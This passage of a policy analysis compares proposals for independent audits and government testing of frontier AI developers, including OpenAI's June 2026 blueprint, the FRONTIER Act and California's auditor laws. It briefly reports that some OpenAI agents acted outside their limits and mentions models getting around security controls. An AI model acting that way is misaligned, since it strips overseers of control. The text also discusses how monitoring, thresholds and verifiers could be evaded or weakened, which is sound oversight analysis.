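| July 2025 proposal | Nothing | Not applicable | No audit duty |
| June 2026 framework | Examine models and review risk reports | Within six months of enactment | Short fixed delay; licensing and a government evaluator undated |
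| October 2026 draft bill | Evaluate developers and models periodically | No date reported | Unclear |
| November 2026 essay | Test models under government authority or licence; work inside companies | No date reported | Apparently an undated endorsement |

### Self-interest and lost time

A company can gain from rules it already meets if its rivals have to spend money to catch up. Anthropic could be suspected of seeking this advantage with its 2025 proposal. It acknowledged that the framework it wanted to make compulsory resembled its own, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. It argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing these disclosures later. That is a real benefit, but the proposal required little change from Anthropic. The June 2026 evaluator duty also resembles something the company had already tried, since METR had reviewed one of its risk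 reports.

The November principles are harder to explain this way. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable new model to help build later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try only 14 days, so the law would require much more than the company does now.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, goes further and claims that Anthropic and its associates control the organisations that would do the evaluating, citing shared funding and personal relationships. Such ties would not prove control, but they matter. The conflict test in the June framework might miss some of them, because an evaluator funded by donors who own Anthropic shares has no financial interest of its own in the company. The proposed funding disclosures could reveal the connection if a regulator insisted on them, but the regulator would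 also have to be willing to reject an evaluator because of it.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic gave its fullest reply to this charge in March 2024, when it argued that third-party testing builds expertise outside the large companies and so makes capture less likely, provided the compulsory tests are few and narrow. This argument is persuasive if the evaluators are funded independently, but less so under the October draft, which would let developers pay them.

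The company's caution may also have caused delay. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that he feared policymakers' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI's progress. He did not blame Anthropic's earlier proposals for that. His defence of them is reasonable for compulsory safety tests but weaker for compliance audits, which do not require anyone to know what form a catastrophe will take. By mid-2025 auditors would have had plenty of published frameworks to work from.

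The shortage of evaluators cannot explain the change of position either. In July 2025, Anthropic described the field as immature and asked for no outside check. In June 2026, it again described the field as immature but asked for an outside check within six months. Amodei said the danger had become clearer.

The effect of the delay is uncertain. Congress was unlikely to pass an audit law in 2025 whatever Anthropic proposed. The company's position may have had more influence in California, where legislators were considering an audit clause that month and Anthropic was offering them a model law without one.

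## The proposals of OpenAI and other developers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI called for independent audits ten months before Anthropic published its first detailed plan. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he "would require independent audits", according to a transcript on the website hygonews. He wanted experts from outside both the company and its regulator to say whether a model met stated safety thresholds, but he gave no date for these audits. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release.

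The auditors Altman proposed would have checked whether a model's test results met pass marks, whereas the auditors Illinois now requires check whether a company follows its own framework. Altman's version is closer to what the public wants to know, but it requires someone to write the pass marks first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI clearly called for audits only when Senator Kennedy questioned him. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), recommended licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, with internal and external testing before release. It also proposed that experts and organisations develop "external validation mechanisms", which could mean audits or something much lighter.

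### From licences to growth

In another 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, but admitted that it did not yet know how the public could set limits on them. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, as Jolyen notes in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. The bill included many duties besides a yearly audit, so OpenAI's opposition does not show that it objected to the audit.

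By 2025 OpenAI's public emphasis had changed. Axios (2025) reported in March that the top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about growth and beating China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the White House science office two sets of policy proposals that year. His March submission (2025) opens with President Trump's words about American dominance, and his October submission (2025) opens with the United States' lead in AI. In May, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier.

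In February 2026 Altman again called for "something like the IAEA", the international agency that inspects nuclear sites. Hours later, in the Hindustan Times article *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, Lehane described a much looser arrangement, in which a "nascent" network of national AI safety institutes would gradually agree on standards. These institutes test models and give advice, but no treaty lets them inspect anyone.

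### Three outside checks in the June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is the company's most detailed plan for a federal law. It proposes a yearly compliance audit, periodic technical assessments by certified private bodies, and government evaluation of the most capable models before release.

For the **compliance audit**, large developers would "annually retain" an independent third party to check whether they had met the law's safety requirements. The auditor would look at how the company carried out its safety framework, and at its internal controls and governance. The proposal closely follows the Illinois bill, which had passed the state legislature six days earlier with OpenAI's support. But the blueprint gives no start date for audits, while the Illinois bill set one of 2028. It also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who reads the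 report or what makes an auditor independent. A nine-page policy paper can reasonably leave such details to Congress, though it could easily have included a start date.

The audit might be more demanding than the one in Illinois. The blueprint would require "appropriate safeguards" and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor who had to check compliance with every requirement might need to decide what "appropriate" means, as an auditor under SB 1047 would have had to decide what was reasonable.

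OpenAI also wants the audits to follow common standards, so that one audit could satisfy several governments and save companies a lot of duplicated work. But nobody has written the standards, and OpenAI does not say whether audits could begin without them. The blueprint therefore either endorses compliance audits without setting a date or postpones them until the standards exist.

The technical assessments would go deeper, covering the company's security, its most capable internal models, how it monitors those models and whether its safeguards work. They would also track progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Only organisations certified by CAISI, the federal testing centre, could carry out the assessments, and they would report their findings to CAISI. CAISI would therefore have to write standards and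 set up a certification process before the assessments could begin.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's own evaluations would cover a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. They would become compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI does not say who would decide when it did. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, so a company could release a model after a bad result as long as it published the findings and its response to them. In 2023, by contrast, Altman had wanted tests that a model "has to pass".

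A developer could also release a model with no evaluation result. The law would set a time limit for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Suppose the limit were 30 days, each evaluation took 21, and CAISI could do only one at a time. If three companies submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish on days 21, 42 and 63, so two of them could release their models before CAISI had finished testing them.

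### The order of the steps

OpenAI calls its approach phased but does not present the phases as a timetable. This table lists the steps in the order the blueprint implies.

| Step | What has to exist first | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it | A federal law | None |
| CAISI hires experts and gets secure computers | Money and hiring powers | None, but OpenAI calls building expertise and capacity the immediate priority |
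| CAISI develops ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement | Experts, and data from developers | None, but OpenAI calls it urgent |
| CAISI writes assessment standards and certifies assessors | Methods of measurement, and organisations that can use them | None |
| Certified assessors examine developers | Standards and certified assessors | None |
| CAISI evaluates the most capable models before release | Enough expertise and capacity | None |
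| Auditors check developers' compliance every year | A federal law, and perhaps common standards | None |
| Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | A "comprehensive federal framework" | None |

None of the plan's steps has a date. The only deadline is the time limit on each CAISI evaluation, which binds the government rather than the companies.

OpenAI proposes going slowly because new institutions are hard to build. It wants CAISI to take on each new duty only when the agency has the people, equipment, money and legal powers to do it well. This is a sensible reason to delay CAISI's evaluations, since an agency that cannot test models properly might give false reassurance, but a poor reason to delay the compliance audits, because private auditors would carry those out.

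### Are there enough auditors?

The most thorough criticism of the blueprint is Khan's line-by-line markup in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She calls the blueprint "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Congress could pass the requirements all at once, but the methods, definitions and assessors they depend on would take years to produce. OpenAI does state some of the prerequisites, such as CAISI's capacity, but not how long they would take.

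Khan argues that the compliance audit also implicitly depends on the certification scheme, because a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". She probably overstates this, since the blueprint requires certification for technical assessors but not for compliance auditors, and Illinois lawmakers had already found firms they thought capable of compliance audits. Her argument is much stronger for the technical assessments, because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

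Khan also questions whether the assessors should be private. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle, but by her count there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up, would not depend on developers' fees and could work more easily with classified information. But they would need the scarce experts that CAISI already lacks. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors could make sense if the number of models grows.

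If private auditors do the work, she wants them replaced regularly and chosen by someone other than the developer. She also points out a gap in public reporting. The company would write and redact its own safety report, and the auditor would check the company's compliance but not whether the report was complete or the redactions were fair. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after the blueprint, would have the evaluator check the redactions.

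Khan's concern about standards is harder to fix. CAISI would write them with the developers, partly from measurements the developers supplied, so companies could influence what counts as dangerous without having a vote. Excluding the companies would not work because they have much of the expertise. Khan instead suggests published methods, independent checks of those methods and a final decision by the public body.

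### A test that cannot stop a release

Zvi Mowshowitz liked the blueprint much more. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* he called it "highly reasonable" and said it exceeded his expectations. He found it hard to object to an evaluation that has a time limit and cannot block a release by itself. He thought that if the results were alarming enough, national security officials would step in whether or not the law required it, and the major companies would cooperate.

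Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified methods, would keep the process from becoming a licensing system. People who fear that officials would delay useful products or favour some companies over others will see the lack of a veto as an advantage.

Khan thinks the arrangement is workable for most risks but weakest for the worst ones. A company that ignored CAISI's advice would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits later, but these would not undo a catastrophe. She is more critical of the time limit, which would weaken the requirement most when CAISI had the most work. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or giving CAISI enough money to keep up. She reads a House draft bill from June as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects salaries to be a bigger problem than computing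 costs.

The time limit also undermines Mowshowitz's argument. Officials can react to an alarming result only if CAISI has one to show them, and it may not have one when its time runs out.

### "Reverse federalism" and a possible gap

OpenAI calls its political strategy "reverse federalism". States would first pass similar laws, and Congress would then turn their common content into a national law that overrides state laws on the same risks. This override, called "preemption", would spare companies from following many different sets of rules.

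Khan worries most about timing, because Congress can cancel state laws the day it passes a bill but would need longer to produce standards and assessors. If Congress cancelled the state audit rules in mid-2027 and made federal audits wait for common standards that weren't ready until 2029, the Illinois audits would never begin, and for two years no law in the country would require an audit of a frontier developer.

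OpenAI says that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", and its public policy agenda repeats the condition. But "in place" could mean when Congress passes the framework or when the first auditors start work. Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal requirements by adopting Illinois's condition that a federal replacement must include comparable audits, and by ending each state duty on the day its replacement begins.

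Mowshowitz has a different worry about preemption. He would let federal law replace state rules on similar subjects, including auditing, but he fears a ban on all state laws about frontier risk, followed by years in which Congress does nothing more. He also doubts that fines of a million dollars would make a large company comply, and he thinks the federal government might not enforce the law or might enforce it selectively. His narrower version of preemption would leave states free to deal with new dangers, but it would still cancel the Illinois audits, so it does not solve the timing problem.

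It is also unclear how much the states agree on audits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists independent audits among the core elements on which California, New York and Illinois have aligned, but only Illinois requires them. Later in the post, he more accurately credits Illinois with adding independent verification. He also thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. On that view, a state could require a compliance audit but probably not a test of whether a company's safeguards work, and a federal test would have to wait for CAISI.

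OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the company's talk of reverse federalism. Both lead to this override, known as preemption, but under OpenAI's blueprint it would come in exchange for federal safety rules, whereas a political campaign could win it without them.

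### September 2026: a bill and a harder test

OpenAI's calls for regulation became more urgent after some of its AI agents acted outside their limits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted shared protocols for independent assessment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before release. The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail and have its release delayed, which would be stricter than the June blueprint. Stanciuc does not say who would run the gates.

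Lehane wanted Congress to pass a law before it adjourned in December. Audits would not necessarily have started soon afterward, because the law could still have contained every condition in the June blueprint.

He also backed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for outside evaluators and auditors. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of the four before but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. In June, Amodei had given a similar reason for Anthropic's change of position. Supporting SB 813 committed OpenAI to little, however, because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes, the law does not itself require developers to hire an auditor.

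Later that month Lehane went further at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, where he supported the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. An independent organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The auditor would therefore have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which a compliance audit does not do.

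CBS News describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, although the company had already asked for federal audits in its June blueprint. Its support for a provision in an actual bill was new. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill as a whole, so the company could still oppose it over another clause, and if the bill failed, the audit provision would fail too.

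Lehane repeated the call for independent assessments on 4 November, in an agenda for the 2028 presidential election that also included ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. Jolyen reports that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards because of its record on earlier proposals. Her doubt is fair, although OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is evidence against it.

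### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals do not commit Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI to accepting compulsory audits. The Frontier Model Forum's view is that outside assessments complement a company's own, which is compatible with either supporting or opposing a law that required outside assessments.

In a passage about international standards, Lehane praises the "thoughtful ideas" in a July 2026 paper by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Lehane doesn't say whether those ideas include audits.

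### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his principles for legislation, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems should exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should keep control of AI as it becomes more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would form part of safety standards shared between companies. Before a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI has found such monitoring harder as models improve.

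The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the actual pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A lower number means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides up text, so companies cannot simply compare their scores. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total probability of one in 10,000. If one splits the sentence into four pieces and the other into eight, their perplexities are 10,000^(1/4), or 10, and 10,000^(1/8), or about 3.2. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the sentence equally well. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard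 to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

An independent tester could solve part of this problem by giving every model the same unpublished text and dividing by the number of characters instead of pieces. OpenAI currently calculates its published figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have a reason to choose a method that kept it there.

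Somebody would also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's post names no outside auditor, gives no date, and leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. But the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards, and that the pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. That is a good reason to want an outside auditor, who could find out if given access to all the developers.

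## Licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and California's auditor laws

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill whose audit requirement OpenAI backed in September 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire government-licensed private verifiers. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law the same month, regulate private auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Both approaches draw on the idea of a regulated market, a version of which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar version to legislators.

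### How a market of verifiers would work

The government would set the result it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, without prescribing how to test for it. Private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would apply for a licence by showing that they could tell whether a developer achieves that result. If an IVO approved developers who fell short, the government could revoke the IVO's licence.

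The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises the terms for developers in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined would need certification from a licensed IVO and would get partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit in return. The developer would also be the IVO's source of income. Hadfield and Clark would let an IVO impose meaningful penalties on a developer while keeping it as a client. Fathom's version omits this power, so the IVO's main sanction would be to refuse certification and lose the fee.

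In a July statement from Fathom (2026), Freedman argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Rules that describe particular tests would soon be out of date, but competing IVOs could keep improving their tests. He has also argued that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" about a model from political choices about what to do with it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

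Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill requires verification for the biggest companies and adds a compliance audit for a wider group. Both groups include only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill's financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

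| Group | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, and an IVO assessment at least every six months |

The spending test would cover companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would need a compliance audit under the federal bill, but would fall far below Illinois's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. A company that earned $600 million last year but had spent only $700 million on AI in three years would exceed Illinois's threshold but would not need the federal audit.

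The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including its rules on independence and on what the auditor must report. But the auditor would have a clearer right of access, covering staff and computer systems as well as documents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could make it harder for companies to write promises too vague to check.

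The federal bill's fines are also much heavier. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, whereas the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so a large developer that hired its auditor 90 days late could owe up to $90 million.

An IVO would have a harder question to answer: are the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards adequate? The assessment would include models that the company uses only internally. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. With only one possible catastrophe, a model would pass if

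*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *L* is the loss from the catastrophe and *p* is the chance that it happens.

Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 0.5% would approve the model, and one that estimated it at 2% would not. There is no generally accepted method for settling which estimate is right.

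A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. If the benefits were $1 trillion, the same test would allow any chance of catastrophe below 10%. The bill sets no limit on risk that applies regardless of benefits, and it doesn't specify how to value lives or whose benefits count. The Under Secretary could settle some of this when writing the minimum requirements for assessments.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could read the unredacted version, which Illinois officials have no clear right to do.

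An IVO could not fine a developer or stop a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The bill lists no penalty for a developer that replies on time but declines to fix a less urgent danger, although the Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrections. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

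A developer would get no protection from lawsuits in return for taking part. The bill protects the IVO instead.

### When the first verification would be due

Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client, so the length of that delay would depend on licensing rather than a fixed deadline.

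Before then, Congress would have to pass the bill, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to appoint the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, including time to publish a draft and take public comments. Applicants would then submit plans describing their methods, staff and subcontractors. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence.

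The dates below assume, for illustration, that the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and that the first licence came a year later.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for safety frameworks and IVO licences | 180 days after enactment | 28 August 2027 |
| Large developers publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor | One year after enactment | 1 March 2028 |
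| Under Secretary licenses the first IVO | None | 1 March 2028 |
| Very large developers hire an IVO | One year after the first licence | 1 March 2029 |
| First IVO report | Apparently six months after the IVO starts | 1 September 2029 |

In this example, the first judgment on whether a company's safeguards are adequate could come two and a half years after enactment. Even if the Under Secretary granted a licence on the deadline for writing the rules, the report could come as late as February 2029.

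The licensing test could cause a much longer delay. The Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry, and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the standard. Because experts agree on so little, a cautious official could reject every applicant. An official who disliked the scheme could leave the applications unanswered. In either case, no developer would ever have to undergo an assessment.

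The deadline for every very large developer would start running once one IVO had a licence, even if that IVO could serve only one or two developers. The extra year may be meant to give other IVOs time to get licences, but neither the bill nor the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs had licences, how much work they could take on and how independent they were, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

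The July bill gives the licensing to the Under Secretary, with no funding clause for that work, and doesn't mention CAISI, the federal testing centre. Obernolte and Trahan released a broader discussion draft in June in which CAISI would have certified the IVOs, according to Tech Times. That draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

### State laws and the new Congress

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. The override would have lasted three years under the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy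 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill gives it no end date.

This would create the kind of gap Khan warned about when she criticized OpenAI's blueprint. States would lose their powers on enactment, up to a year before developers had any federal duty to follow a safety framework, and in the meantime there might be no American law requiring one. The delay to audits would be shorter. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, federal compliance audits would be due by 1 March 2028, two months after the Illinois audits would have begun. California's new auditor laws would probably survive, because they impose duties on auditors rather than developers.

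The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could then join the other parts of the June draft in a package ready for a floor vote in December.

The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws that are less strict than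 the federal one.

Trahan published a summary of this "floor preemption" on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so the rewritten version would have to be introduced in the next Congress. At a conference on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said he did not expect any comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

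Illinois might lose its audits even if the federal law set only a minimum standard. Somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was stricter, and they might decide it wasn't, because it gives auditors narrower access and sets lower fines. In that case, the wording of Trahan's new text would determine whether Illinois could keep its audits until the federal ones began.

### California regulates auditors first

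Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the voluntary status of IVO. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors to register. When Bauer-Kahan's committee proposed audits starting in 2030, it did not assign any agency to help the auditing industry grow. California now has an agency with that job, but the state still does not require audits of frontier developers.

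From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a developer voluntarily hired a firm to check whether it was doing so, the firm would probably have to register.

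The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois, judging by a law-firm summary on Mondaq. An auditor cannot have any financial, business, employment or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It cannot review its own earlier work, so a firm that designed a developer's testing procedure could not audit it. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face action by the attorney general.

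The report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limits and any repairs needed. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. That would make a favourable conclusion easier to check later than it may be in Illinois.

A registered auditor can also apply to become an IVO. To qualify, it must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. Once designated, it must report yearly on its methods, governance and funding.

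The main benefit for developers is a possible advantage in court. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. This protection is much weaker than in the regulatory model Scholl describes. An audit could also damage a company's defence if the report listed a fault the company never repaired. Developers that already expect a good report are therefore the most likely to volunteer.

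On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The Government Operations Agency must now publish the criteria and application process for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for when the auditor registry opens: 1 May 2027 in its description of the order and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. Auditors still do not have to register until 2029, more than a year after either date, and developers still have no duty to hire them.

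The order also told the agency to consult national experts on stronger measures and send recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026. The experts were to consider whether IVO staff should work inside frontier companies, whether IVOs should verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the experts would also advise on requiring companies to host IVO staff. It is unclear whether the agency met the deadline. It could have sent the recommendations to the governor's office without publishing them.

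OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws, but business groups objected. BSA | The Software Alliance told MLex (2026) that standards were still developing and that California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate system. AB 1405 already does this in part, because it requires each auditor to have a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization. The objection would be stronger against a law that required audits before the standards were ready.

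### Would developers choose the lenient verifier?

Scholl thinks a market of verifiers would reward speed and low cost over safety. He compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate each package. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs would, but penalties for bad ratings arrived about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

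He expects AI customers to object less to weak checks than customers in some other markets do. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would destroy their own property. But a business that buys an AI service may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

Freedman's case depends on making verifiers accountable for results. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Whether the threat of revocation would deter leniency depends on how likely a lenient verifier is to get caught.

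Suppose an honest but unfavourable report would lose an IVO a client worth $5 million in future profit, and the IVO's licence is worth $50 million. The IVO would profit from leniency unless its chance of losing the licence as a result were above 10% (5/50). If only a catastrophe could expose the leniency, and the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty would be $50,000. The threat of revocation after a disaster would therefore do little to stop an IVO from pleasing its clients.

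The FRONTIER Act is better than that because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings at any time, without waiting for a disaster. If the Under Secretary repeated one assessment in five and had an even chance of recognising leniency each time, a lenient IVO would face the 10% risk in the example.

Revocation would also be compulsory if models an IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This would give IVOs a strong reason, which credit-rating agencies apparently lacked, to report faults.

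The Under Secretary might still not use the power. Scholl points out that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of having too few left. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one might leave some developers without a verifier. Leniency would also be hard to prove under a standard that weighs benefits against risk, since an IVO could defend a low estimate of the risk as its professional judgment.

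Lawsuits would add very little pressure. Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but the bill goes further. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO, even a careless one, over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. This is only partly right, because under the rating scheme that Anthropic suggested in June, evaluators would still compete for good ratings rather than to please clients. The FRONTIER Act appears to leave the choice with the developer. In a September letter that Jefferson Public Radio describes, more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggested instead that companies give several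 evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make one lenient report easier to spot.

### Testing by government agencies

A government that has to recheck private assessments could also test the models itself. According to MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

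The arrangement may have been less voluntary in practice. *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer published in Hyperdimensional later that month, argued that the order had become a licensing system. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 appeared to be available only to a few American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what standard a model had to meet. The essay carries a disclaimer that it is not OpenAI's view. Its complaint about secrecy has some support from MLex, which reported in September that critics faulted the administration for keeping testing details private.

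The same essay describes CAISI as barely functioning. Senior officials fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, days after he was hired. For much of the crisis that followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. Tech Times put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, compared with £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute. These accounts date from June, so CAISI's position may have changed.

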